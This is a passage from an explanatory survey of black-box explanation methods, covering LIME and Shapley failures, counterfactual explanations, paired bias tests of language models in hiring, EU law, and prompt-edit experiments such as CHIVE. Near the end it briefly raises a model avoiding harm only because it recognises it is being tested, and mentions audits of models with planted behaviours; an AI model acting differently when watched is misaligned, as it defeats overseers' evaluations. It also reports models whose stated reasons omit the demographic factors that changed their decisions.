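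Amoukou and Brunel tested LIME and Shapley values on a model that outputs X₁ + X₂ when a sixth input is zero or negative, and X₃ + X₄ when it is positive. Each case uses only one pair, but some of LIME's altered copies use the other, so LIME gives that pair some credit too. Shapley values have the same problem, because they average over cases that use the other pair. Amoukou and Brunel report that LIME identified the inputs in use 53% of the time and exact Shapley values 41%. Choosing at random among the four would give 50%.

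The 41% is puzzling because the Shapley formula gives an input in use three times as much credit as an idle input of the same size, which should make about 80% of the picks correct. The measured rates may therefore reflect details of the test, but idle inputs receive credit because of the formula itself.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests attribution methods on small neural networks built by hand so that the correct attributions are known. When the network computed a weighted sum, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which also fits a linear formula, made no error. When a yes/no input determined how much another input counted, their mean squared errors were about 0.10 and 0.13. Part of this error comes from how the correct attributions were defined. Lee and colleagues derived them by resetting inputs to a baseline, so methods that divide joint effects among inputs will give different values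 even when they work as intended.

Their test on a language model avoids this objection. They trained a small model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt, then measured how much of the attribution fell on that word. Simply removing words scored a perfect 1.00, compared with 0.37 for LIME and 0.14 for Kernel SHAP. The test suits removal because a single word decides the output. On another version of the model, which responded to the trigger less reliably, no method scored above 0.08.

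Larger networks can also be tested if they behave like a patchwork of linear formulas, as many do, because software can extract the exact formula for each patch. Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang did this in *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models* for networks trained on the German credit data. For 50 applicants, they compared the five features that LIME and SHAP ranked as most important with the exact ranking. Agreement fell as the number of patches grew. In a network with 634 patches, LIME put the right feature in the right position only 12.8% of the time, and SHAP 18.8%.

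That network had overfitted its training data, so a careful developer would not have chosen it. Some disagreement is also expected because the exact formula describes a small region, while LIME by default summarises a wider one. It is harder to explain in these ways why LIME's agreement with the exact ranking varied between types of model. On one dataset about toxicity to aquatic life, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.998 for a neural network, but −0.04 for a model that added up one smooth curve per feature. Someone with only black-box access may not know which type of model they are explaining.

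### Explanatory inversion

An explanation method uses the model's outputs, so it might credit an input that is merely correlated with the output. In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this explanatory inversion, meaning that the explanation depends on the output itself instead of on how the inputs produce it.

They provoked the problem by training models normally and then tampering with the test data. Their tabular data had six inputs, of which only two mattered. In the test data, they replaced one of the other four with a noisy copy of the output. The model had never learned to use this input, so a faithful explanation should have given it no weight. For a classifier of circles and squares, they added a bright pixel to the corner of every picture of a square. For a text classifier that detected "apple" or "banana", they inserted "peach"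 into 95% of the sentences containing either word.

They measured inversion with a score that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete):

inversion = √{[R² + (1 − F)²] / 2}

R is the correlation between changes in the attributions and changes in the output when inputs are perturbed. F is higher when the attributions are larger for inputs whose removal changes the output. The table gives the scores as percentages.

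| Test | Method | Normal test data | With the misleading input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, random forest | LIME | 21.8 | 39.9 |
| Table, random forest | SHAP | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| Images, neural network | LIME | 53.8 | 62.1 |
| Images, neural network | SHAP | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| Text, small language model | LIME | 58.0 | 58.5 |
| Text, small language model | SHAP | 60.9 | 70.8 |

A weakness of the score is that R would penalise a perfect attribution of a plain weighted sum, because raising an input changes the output and that input's correct Shapley value by the same amount. But most of the rise for the random forest came from F, which fell from 70.3% to 45.9% for LIME. The damage to LIME's attributions was also limited, as their similarity to the true importances fell only from 85.9% to 81.4%.

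Tan and colleagues propose a remedy that also needs only queries to the model. They perturb each input slightly without changing the output, recompute the attributions, and shrink the attributions that fluctuate. This lowered LIME's score on the tampered table from 39.9% to 29.8%.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should make high-stakes decisions with models that people can read. If a surrogate matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. An imperfect surrogate must be wrong in some cases, and if it agrees with the model 90% of the time, the people affected cannot tell whether they are in the other 10%.

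Even close agreement may be misleading, because the surrogate can use different features from the original model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations, and the journalists' model could not settle whether it does.

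Rudin supports her argument by calling the trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features. She reports that a list of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of those factors, more than half of the questionnaires contain at least one error.

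The evidence on accuracy is strongest for data like these. Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, and no one has found a short list of rules that can do what a large language model does. Where a black box is already in use, an approximation may be the best explanation an outsider can get.

A surrogate can also be useful without being entirely right, provided users know it is an approximation. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend estimating each explanation's faithfulness and showing the estimate to the user. They used LIME on a classifier that distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. LIME only had to show them where to look, because they could check the training data directly. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the messages,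 and 99% of those were about atheism.

Rudin's proposal leaves room for this use, though she would call such outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. They are still not sufficient for every purpose. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) warns that LIME may be unsuitable where the law requires a complete explanation of a decision.

The toy lender could satisfy both sides by adopting the additive formula as its model. All eight decisions would stay the same, and a favoured postcode would then add 0.15 to every applicant's score. But only the lender can make that change, and for an applicant trying to understand the present model, the formula still misstates the effect of postcodes.

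## Finding the change that would have altered a decision

A refused applicant may care more about what would have got them the loan than about how the lender scores people in general. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. The person can use this information without understanding the model, and anyone who can submit a second application can check it.

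### Searching for the smallest change

Many different changes could reverse a decision, so Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest one. If x is the original input, f is the model and y′ is the desired output, they search for the altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ:  λ [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The first term is a penalty for missing the desired output, and d is the distance between the altered input and the original. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the distance. In practice, the search gradually raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. Repeating the search from different random starting points can find several suitable altered inputs.

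The toy lender refuses the applicant with a high income, high debt and an ordinary postcode, whose score is 0.4. Let f be 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, set y′ to 1, and let d be the number of features changed. If the application stays the same, the objective is λ, because the output misses the target by 1. If the applicant lowers the debt or changes the postcode, the objective is 1, because either change alone gets the loan. When λ is above 1, these two changes tie for the best solution.

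An outsider could find both by submitting three altered applications, one for each feature. Models with many features, or with features such as income that can take any value, need a more efficient search. Wachter and colleagues searched with an optimiser normally used to train neural networks. It relies on the model's gradients, which black-box access does not provide. However, the person who receives the explanation needs no access to the model.

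### Distance, feasibility and what a person can change

The smallest change depends on how one compares, say, £1,000 of income with one year of employment. Wachter and colleagues suggest the distance

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how far feature k typically lies from its median in the data. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if the feature varies a lot between people. Adding up absolute differences also favours large changes to a few features over small changes to many, which makes the result easier to explain. Yes/no features need separate treatment. If more than half of all applicants have an ordinary postcode, for example, the median absolute deviation of postcode is zero and the formula fails.

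The choice of distance can substantially change the advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With a distance that ignored the different scales of the features, the search returned a grade average of 8.4, far outside the normal range, and an exam score of 20.6. After they adjusted for scale, it returned 2.9 and 34.1, so the main change was now to the exam score instead of the grade average.

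A counterfactual input must also be feasible, meaning that it describes something that could exist. Pixel changes too small for people to notice can make an image classifier give a completely different answer. The altered image satisfies the mathematical definition of a nearby counterfactual, but it explains little to a person. Wachter and colleagues suggest that such images lie just outside the space of real images.

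Some changes look feasible but are beyond anyone's control. When Wachter and colleagues restricted race to its two recorded values, the search always changed Black students' race to White. The students couldn't use this as advice, but it is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. An applicant seeking advice would leave such features out of the search, while an investigator looking for discrimination would keep them in.

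Even a change that someone can make may have side effects. A counterfactual explanation assumes that everything else stays the same, but an applicant who sells a car to pay off debt might lose a job that requires driving. The toy lender would then refuse the application, because low debt and a low income give a score of 0.3. Wachter and colleagues suggest considering combined changes, such as a new income together with a new career. A counterfactual explanation also applies only to the current model, which the lender may have retrained by the time the applicant tries again.

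### Two true explanations

The applicant who scored 0.4 would have scored 0.6 with low debt, or 0.7 with a favoured postcode. Both explanations are true, and each involves changing a single feature. If the lender mentions only the debt, the applicant gets practical advice but never learns that the same application from another address would have succeeded. Mentioning only the postcode might lead the applicant to move house when paying off a loan would have been enough.

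A lender can choose whether to tell an applicant that a different postcode or a different level of debt would have changed the decision, without saying anything false. To report the debt, it only has to treat a change of postcode as a larger distance than a change of debt, which is easy to justify because moving is difficult. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, and warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

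Collecting explanations from many applicants may not expose the postcode either. The toy lender refuses five of the eight kinds of applicant. Three of those five have a low income combined with low debt, a favoured postcode or both. For them, the smallest change that would reverse the refusal is always a higher income, so even an honest lender would never mention postcodes to them.

### Paired tests for discrimination

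Someone who suspects that a particular feature matters can change it and see whether the result differs. In a paired test for discrimination, an investigator submits two applications that differ only in a protected trait, such as race or sex, or in a proxy for it. A proxy is a feature correlated with the trait, as postcode is with ethnicity in a segregated city.

Economists used these tests on human employers long before anyone used them on AI. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a 2004 study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

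The toy lender's eight possible applications form four pairs that differ only in postcode.

| Other features | Ordinary postcode | Favoured postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt | 0.1, refuse | 0.1, refuse |
| Low income, low debt | 0.3, refuse | 0.3, refuse |
| High income, high debt | 0.4, refuse | 0.7, approve |
| High income, low debt | 0.6, approve | 0.9, approve |

Changing the postcode changes the decision in only one of the four pairs. An investigator who tests only low-income pairs will find no postcode effect, however many they submit. One who sees decisions but not scores will also find none among applicants with a high income and low debt. A negative result therefore applies only to the kinds of applicant tested and the output measured.

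With a large number of pairs, investigators need to separate a real preference from chance. McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the two applications got different decisions. If b pairs favour one group and c favour the other, the statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time by chance if there were no preference. Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model from 2023, on 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles with different names. It favoured the White name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443. The statistic is about 186, and the gap in callback rates is 510/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

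The test measures the net change in decisions, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a model favoured White names in 900 pairs and Black names in another 900, the test would show no overall gap, even though the name had changed the decision in 1,800 pairs.

### Language models as recruiters

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested language models on 111 information technology résumés, changing the candidate's name and pronouns to signal race and gender. They asked each model whether to interview the candidate and told it not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. When Karvonen and Marks added Meta's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page, three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) giving yes-or-no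 answers favoured Black candidates over White ones by 6 to 9 percentage points. Across all the models and settings, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates.

Asking the commercial models to give brief reasons before answering removed the racial gap in the Meta setting. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For the conditions with significant gaps, Karvonen and Marks searched the stated reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them. None of the reasons mentioned race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés whose versions got different decisions from Claude 4 Sonnet, and again found no mention of either in its reasons.

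In one of these pairs, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" on the same résumé. Both explanations noted the candidate's long experience and military background, but Williams's described her skills as transferable, while Baker's cited his lack of experience at a modern technology company. A single pair could be due to chance, because language models can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. The stronger evidence is that, in this setting, the model's interview rate was 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female candidates.

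In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) deal with this randomness by asking how editing a prompt changes the probability of a given kind of output, instead of whether it changes a single output.

Removing names from résumés doesn't necessarily remove signs of race. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college can also signal prestige or region, so this result alone does not show that race was responsible. But Karvonen and Marks also neutralised patterns associated with race in the open models' activations, which required white-box access, and this greatly reduced the gap.

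*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports a similar problem with anonymised résumés in Singapore. Across 18 models, the languages listed helped reveal ethnicity, and hobbies and activities helped reveal gender. Résumés associated with Chinese and Caucasian men did better than those associated with Malay and Indian women. Asking the models for reasons did not reliably reduce the bias.

Models differ in how often they mention race and gender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) ran paired tests on seven models with 1,336 hiring inputs and found unmentioned preferences of about 3 to 5 percentage points, again for female candidates and those with Black-sounding names. It counted a factor as unmentioned if the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed, which is a looser standard than complete silence. Grok 4.1 Fast often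 discussed demographics openly, and mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its initial responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

The results also depend on the model tested. In Gao and colleagues' study of 14 models, the only one from 2023 favoured White names. The models from 2024 onward either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. The models answered in one word, so they gave no reasons to examine.

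Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They sent the models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any demographic difference they measured.

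This could mean that newer models discriminate less, but the tests differ too much to be sure. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts and only 12 basic profiles in each field, while Karvonen and Marks found large gaps only after adding details about the employer. The short prompts may have missed the conditions under which names matter, just as low-income pairs miss the toy lender's use of postcodes. When the models were shown identical applications side by side with different names, they also described the comparison as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, without being offered that answer. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on disguised comparisons for their ranking results.

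The two versions in a pair can also differ in more than the trait being tested. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made female and male versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models, most of them older, to estimate salaries. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions, the opposite direction from the interview decisions above. But the versions also described the candidates differently, using words such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men. In a separate experiment on 300 résumés, the researchers varied this wording independently. Where the names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap.

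### What European law asks of an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

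The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, which seemed to contradict the assessment.

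The CJEU held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her personal data it used. Giving her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

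The court said that the Austrian court "could" find a counterfactual explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible, if it told CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), uses the same word. Companies may therefore be able to meet the requirement with counterfactuals, but the ruling doesn't oblige them to use them. A single counterfactual might also fall short, because if the toy lender mentioned only debt, the applicant would not learn that it had used the postcode.

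Companies that claim trade secrecy must give the protected information to the relevant authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Some critics still think the ruling gives people too little. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* argues that withholding the formula prevents experts from simplifying it for consumers and auditing it on their behalf. An article also called *Dun & Bradstreet* describes the ruling as a "pyrrhic victory" for people contesting AI decisions, partly because it excludes in-depth technical information. Court review of protected material answers some of this criticism, but a consumer has to bring a dispute to get it.

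The law may still change. In July 2026, the Council and Parliament were still considering amendments to the GDPR that the European Commission had proposed in November 2025, according to the digital rights group EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026). EDRi also reports that a draft compromise between member states had dropped a proposal to weaken the GDPR's article on automated decisions. The EU's AI Act, which also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, contains a separate right to an explanation. Goethals and colleagues point out that this right covers the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements.

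### Advice without the model's reasons

One objection to counterfactual explanations is that they tell people what to change without revealing why the model decided as it did. Wachter and colleagues accept that a counterfactual describes how a decision depends on outside facts, not the algorithm's internal logic. They consider this an advantage, because most people could do little with an account of millions of interacting variables.

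Suppose the toy lender has a rival that uses the additive formula from the previous section. That formula gives postcodes a different effect on the score but leads to the same eight decisions, so every refused applicant gets the same counterfactual explanations from both lenders. An applicant could not work out which formula a lender used, even from a complete list of counterfactuals for the decisions.

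The objection is therefore right about process explanations, but behavioural explanations are more useful than it implies. "You would have got the loan at a different address" is the kind of reason that matters for a complaint, because it identifies a fact the refusal depended on. The law students could not act on the finding about race, but it was still good evidence against the network.

A more practical weakness is that the company usually chooses which counterfactuals to disclose, and the recipient may be unable to test them. One query to the toy lender is enough to check whether lower debt would have changed its decision, but a phone customer in CK's position would need the credit agency to run a similar query.

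## Running experiments on a language model's prompts

The toy lender gives an application the same score every time, so a single altered application shows what a change does. A language model's answers vary between runs because it picks each piece of text partly at random, and two answers can also mean the same thing in different words. To find out whether part of a prompt matters, an investigator has to decide what behaviour to look for, collect many responses to the original and altered prompts, and compare how often the behaviour appears.

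### Comparing rates instead of single answers

Suppose someone wants to know whether mentioning a patient's age makes a model more likely to recommend seeing a doctor.

1. Turn the behaviour into a question that has a yes or no answer for any single response, such as "Does the response recommend seeing a doctor?"
2. Send the original prompt many times and count the yeses.
3. Remove the age, leave everything else alone, and send the edited prompt equally many times.
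4. Compare the two rates.

Comparing one response before a prompt edit with one after it gives little evidence of the edit's effect. If the model recommends a doctor half the time with either prompt, the two responses will disagree in half of all such comparisons, and a change from recommending a doctor to not recommending one will be as likely as the reverse. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that this approach is nonetheless common.

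With more responses, a simple test of two proportions can separate an effect from chance. If a of n responses to the original prompt show the behaviour, and b of n responses to the edited prompt do, then

z = (a − b) / √[2n p(1 − p)], where p = (a + b) / 2n

If the edit has no effect, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. A drop from 20 in 30 to 15 in 30 gives z = 1.31, which could easily be chance. The same rates with 300 responses to each prompt give z = 4.14, which is unlikely to be chance. For a behaviour that occurs about half the time, 30 responses per prompt are enough to detect differences of roughly 25 percentage points or more, while 10 are enough only for differences of about 44 points or more.

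When the investigator doesn't know in advance which behaviour to count, they can use a method from Rauba and colleagues that converts each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The investigator measures how similar the original prompt's responses are to each other and to the edited prompt's responses. They then pool all the responses, split them at random many times without querying the model again, and check how often a random split produces as large a difference between the two sets of similarities as the original grouping did. A positive result shows only that the meaning of the responses changed, not how, and the test can miss changes that the similarity measure doesn't register.

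### Edits that change more than one thing

Even a reliable difference in rates may not come from what the investigator meant to change. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every edit to a prompt combines the intended change with an incidental change of wording. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of 919 medical exam questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they merely paraphrased one sentence in each question. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% alone is not evidence of gender bias.

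Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. They applied this comparison to MedPerturb, an earlier study that reported that gender and writing style influenced language models' treatment decisions. Only 5 of their 120 tests showed an effect beyond that of paraphrasing.

Counting changed answers ignores the direction of the changes. Paraphrases might change answers equally in both directions, while changing the gender always led to less treatment. Both edits could then change the same number of answers, even though only the gender edits revealed a bias. Yang and colleagues also tested for direction and found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies. The résumé studies in the previous section partly avoid this problem because they measured net gaps between groups, and random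 changes tend to cancel out.

Models can be very sensitive to wording and layout. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an older study in which changing only formatting details, such as capitals and spacing, shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Collecting more responses to the same prompt doesn't solve this. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose genes from the results of a biological experiment, and two similar prompts led to different choices even when the choices barely varied across repeated runs of each prompt. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the difference may have been legitimate. Still, an investigator who tests only one wording of each version can mistake a quirk of that wording for an effect.

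Investigators often have a language model make the edits, which adds another source of error. *RATE* (2024) found that a model asked to change one attribute of a text, such as its sentiment, may also alter the grammar or tone. To correct for this, it has the model rewrite the edited text to reverse the change, then compares the two rewrites instead of using the original, so that both texts carry the side effects of rewriting.

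### Prompt-counterfactual explanations

Comparing rates can also identify which parts of a prompt are responsible for an output. Goethals and colleagues use a classifier to score every response for a characteristic, such as toxicity or political leaning, and combine the scores from many runs. A prompt-counterfactual explanation is a set of words or sentences whose removal moves the combined score across a threshold, when removing only part of the set would not. The user chooses the threshold and how to combine the scores.

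For example, GPT-2, an early language model, was given the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. The stories were negative on average, but some were positive. Removing the word "horrible" made the average positive, so that word is an explanation for a user who cares about the average. Many stories were still negative, though, so a user who wanted almost no very negative stories would have got a different explanation, or none.

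The search method replaces each word in turn with underscores and collects a new batch of responses each time. It lists the words that are sufficient explanations on their own, then tries combinations of the others, smallest first, until it has five explanations or a minute has passed. With 10 responses per version, a ten-word prompt takes 110 responses before the search reaches any combinations, and longer prompts take more.

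In one test, two small models, LLaMA and OLMo, wrote news stories from the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation". A classifier judged 8 of each model's 10 stories to be right-leaning. For OLMo, hiding "Trump" reduced the count to 0, which makes sense, but hiding "to" reduced it to 1. By the test above, the second drop is too large to dismiss as chance (z = 3.15). But "to" has no political content, and the blank may have disrupted the headline. Saying that "to" mattered is therefore true of the model's behaviour but gives a reader little insight.

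Rare behaviours need many more responses. For toxicity, Goethals and colleagues used 100 per version and a threshold of 5. With one prompt, hiding the word "high" cut OLMo's toxic responses from 6 to 1, which counted as an explanation, but z is only 1.92. They had also picked prompts that produced unusually many toxic responses, so some would probably have produced fewer on a second run without any edit.

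The best evidence comes from new headlines. When OLMo wrote stories for 100 headlines rich in words that had often appeared in explanations, the stories leaned right 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing those words with synonyms lowered the figure to 31.4%. The results for negative stories were weaker. Paraphrasing the sentences named in the explanations reduced average negativity from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing randomly chosen sentences reduced it to 0.31. About a third of the randomly chosen sentences were also named in the explanations, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

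The method also can't explain a model's default behaviour. If a model leans right whatever the prompt, removing words doesn't change the leaning, so the search finds no explanation. Goethals and colleagues note that this result is still informative, because it suggests that the leaning comes from the model, not the prompt.

### An automated investigation

Someone using prompt-counterfactual explanations has to choose a characteristic in advance. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which also looks for behaviours worth explaining. The system uses language models for most of this process.

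1. **Sample.** The model under study, called the target, answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. It gives 30 responses to each.
2. **Screen.** An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviours that occur in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes/no question that defines the behaviour and stays the same from then on.
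3. **Investigate.** The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and another model answers the yes/no question for every one.
4. **Verify.** A judge model scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. For the data used in evaluations, the study kept only investigations that scored at least 8.

A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2 in fees for the models that run it, excluding the cost of running the target.

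In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. Given 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. This kind of mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the investigator renamed the parameters a and b. A two-proportion test gives z = 6.5, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The other experiments narrowed down the cause.

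| Version of the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original (max, min) | 87% |
| Renamed a, b | 3% |
| Renamed multiplier, offset | 10% |
| Only min renamed (max, offset) | 7% |
| Only max renamed (a, min) | 17% |
| Renamed range, offset | 20% |
| Renamed upper, lower | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
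| Request added to find bugs | 43% |

The mistake was just as common without the rest of the script, so the rest of the script did not cause it. The exact words "max" and "min" were not necessary either, because Gemma also made the mistake more than half the time with "upper" and "lower". The investigator concluded that names suggesting the two ends of a range led Gemma to ignore the arithmetic.

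Karvonen and colleagues do not treat these written explanations as ground truth. A language model writes them, and many are probably partly wrong or leave out important causes. For example, the investigator's report rejects the idea that Gemma left out the bug to stay helpful, because the mistake persisted in 43% of responses when the user asked for bugs. But asking for bugs had halved the error rate (z = 3.5), so the user's framing of the task clearly mattered as well. The measured rates are more reliable than the explanation based on them. Even a correct explanation of this kind is behavioural, as Karvonen and colleagues say, and does not show how Gemma's computation went wrong.

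### Turning experiments into test questions

The true cause of a behaviour is usually unknown, so Karvonen and colleagues judged explanations by counterfactual simulatability, which is how much they help someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. They turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discarded the claims in between.

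By these rules, the claim about renaming the parameters a and b is true, because the rate changed by 83 points. A similar claim about the explanatory comment is false, because the rate changed by only 13 points. The request to find bugs changed it by 43 points, which falls in the gap between true and false. The gap is useful because the rates in two batches of 30 responses typically differ by around 13 points by chance when a behaviour occurs about half the time. The drawback is that if a behaviour with a rate of 40% disappears, the change is too small for a claim about it to count as true.

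Some behaviours change for no apparent reason. A small rewording of a prompt might change the name of a story's main character from Sarah to Anna, which nobody could reasonably predict from an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues used language models to remove such cases. One filter dropped claims whose supposed cause was vague. Another had an agent redo each edit from its description alone, and dropped edits whose effects did not recur. A third dropped edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, the filters and the balancing of true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294.

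The filtered claims make a fairer test of explanations, but they can't be used to estimate how often odd behaviour has a clear cause, because the filters deliberately favour cases where it does. More capable target models produced fewer of these cases, so this kind of explanation may become harder to find as models improve. Karvonen and colleagues repeated their main tests on the unfiltered claims and reached the same conclusions.

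### Tools that read activations

White-box access might be expected to help predict the effect of an edit. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.8 a prompt, the target's response and a claim, and asking for the probability that the claim was true. In some trials it could also use one of three tools that read the target's activations:

- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations.
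- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of labelled features.

None of the three helped here, although all had helped in audits of models with deliberately planted behaviours. The score in the table is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

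| Information available to the predictor | Score for Gemma |
|---|---|
| Prompt and response only | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

Results for a second target, Qwen3-8B, were similar. GPT-5.5 did no better with the tools either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse, falling from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder.

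The tools usually picked up both the edited feature and the behaviour, but these were mostly visible in the text already. The predictor needed the causal link between them, and the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included it for only 3 of 479 true claims. The descriptions could also mislead the predictor. In one case, Gemma had to look up information about streaming on Twitch and chose the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned, because it copied the default setting of an unrelated tool listed in the prompt. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

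The tools could only read activations, because altering the prompt would have given the answer away and altering activations might have nearly done so. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, ran the kinds of experiments this restriction rules out. They gave models ethical dilemmas with and without a user's suggestion that the author was in the wrong. They kept one response fixed and compared the probabilities that the model assigned to each piece of it under the two prompts, which avoids the randomness of sampling new responses. Changing the prompt alone could have detected the suggestion's influence but not its route. They also changed activations directly and found that much of the influence passed through the question itself and through spaces and punctuation.

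Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their test is a proxy for harder problems. Anyone who can query the model could run the edits instead of predicting their effects. Their claims also cover only causes that a clean edit can reveal, and most of the behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the study, one of the researchers says that this favours methods based on inputs and outputs. He expects tools that read activations to be more useful where a clean edit is hard to make. For example, a model might refrain from harming someone only because it recognises that it is being tested. Checking this with prompts would require a realistic scenario in which the model could do serious harm, which is very difficult to build.

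The result is a bad sign for tools that people rely on when they can't check the answer, though it doesn't show that internal access is useless. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on such tools as no more than "suggestive evidence".

### Training a model to predict itself

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to predict, yes or no, whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. On behaviours absent from their training data, both models came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's score.

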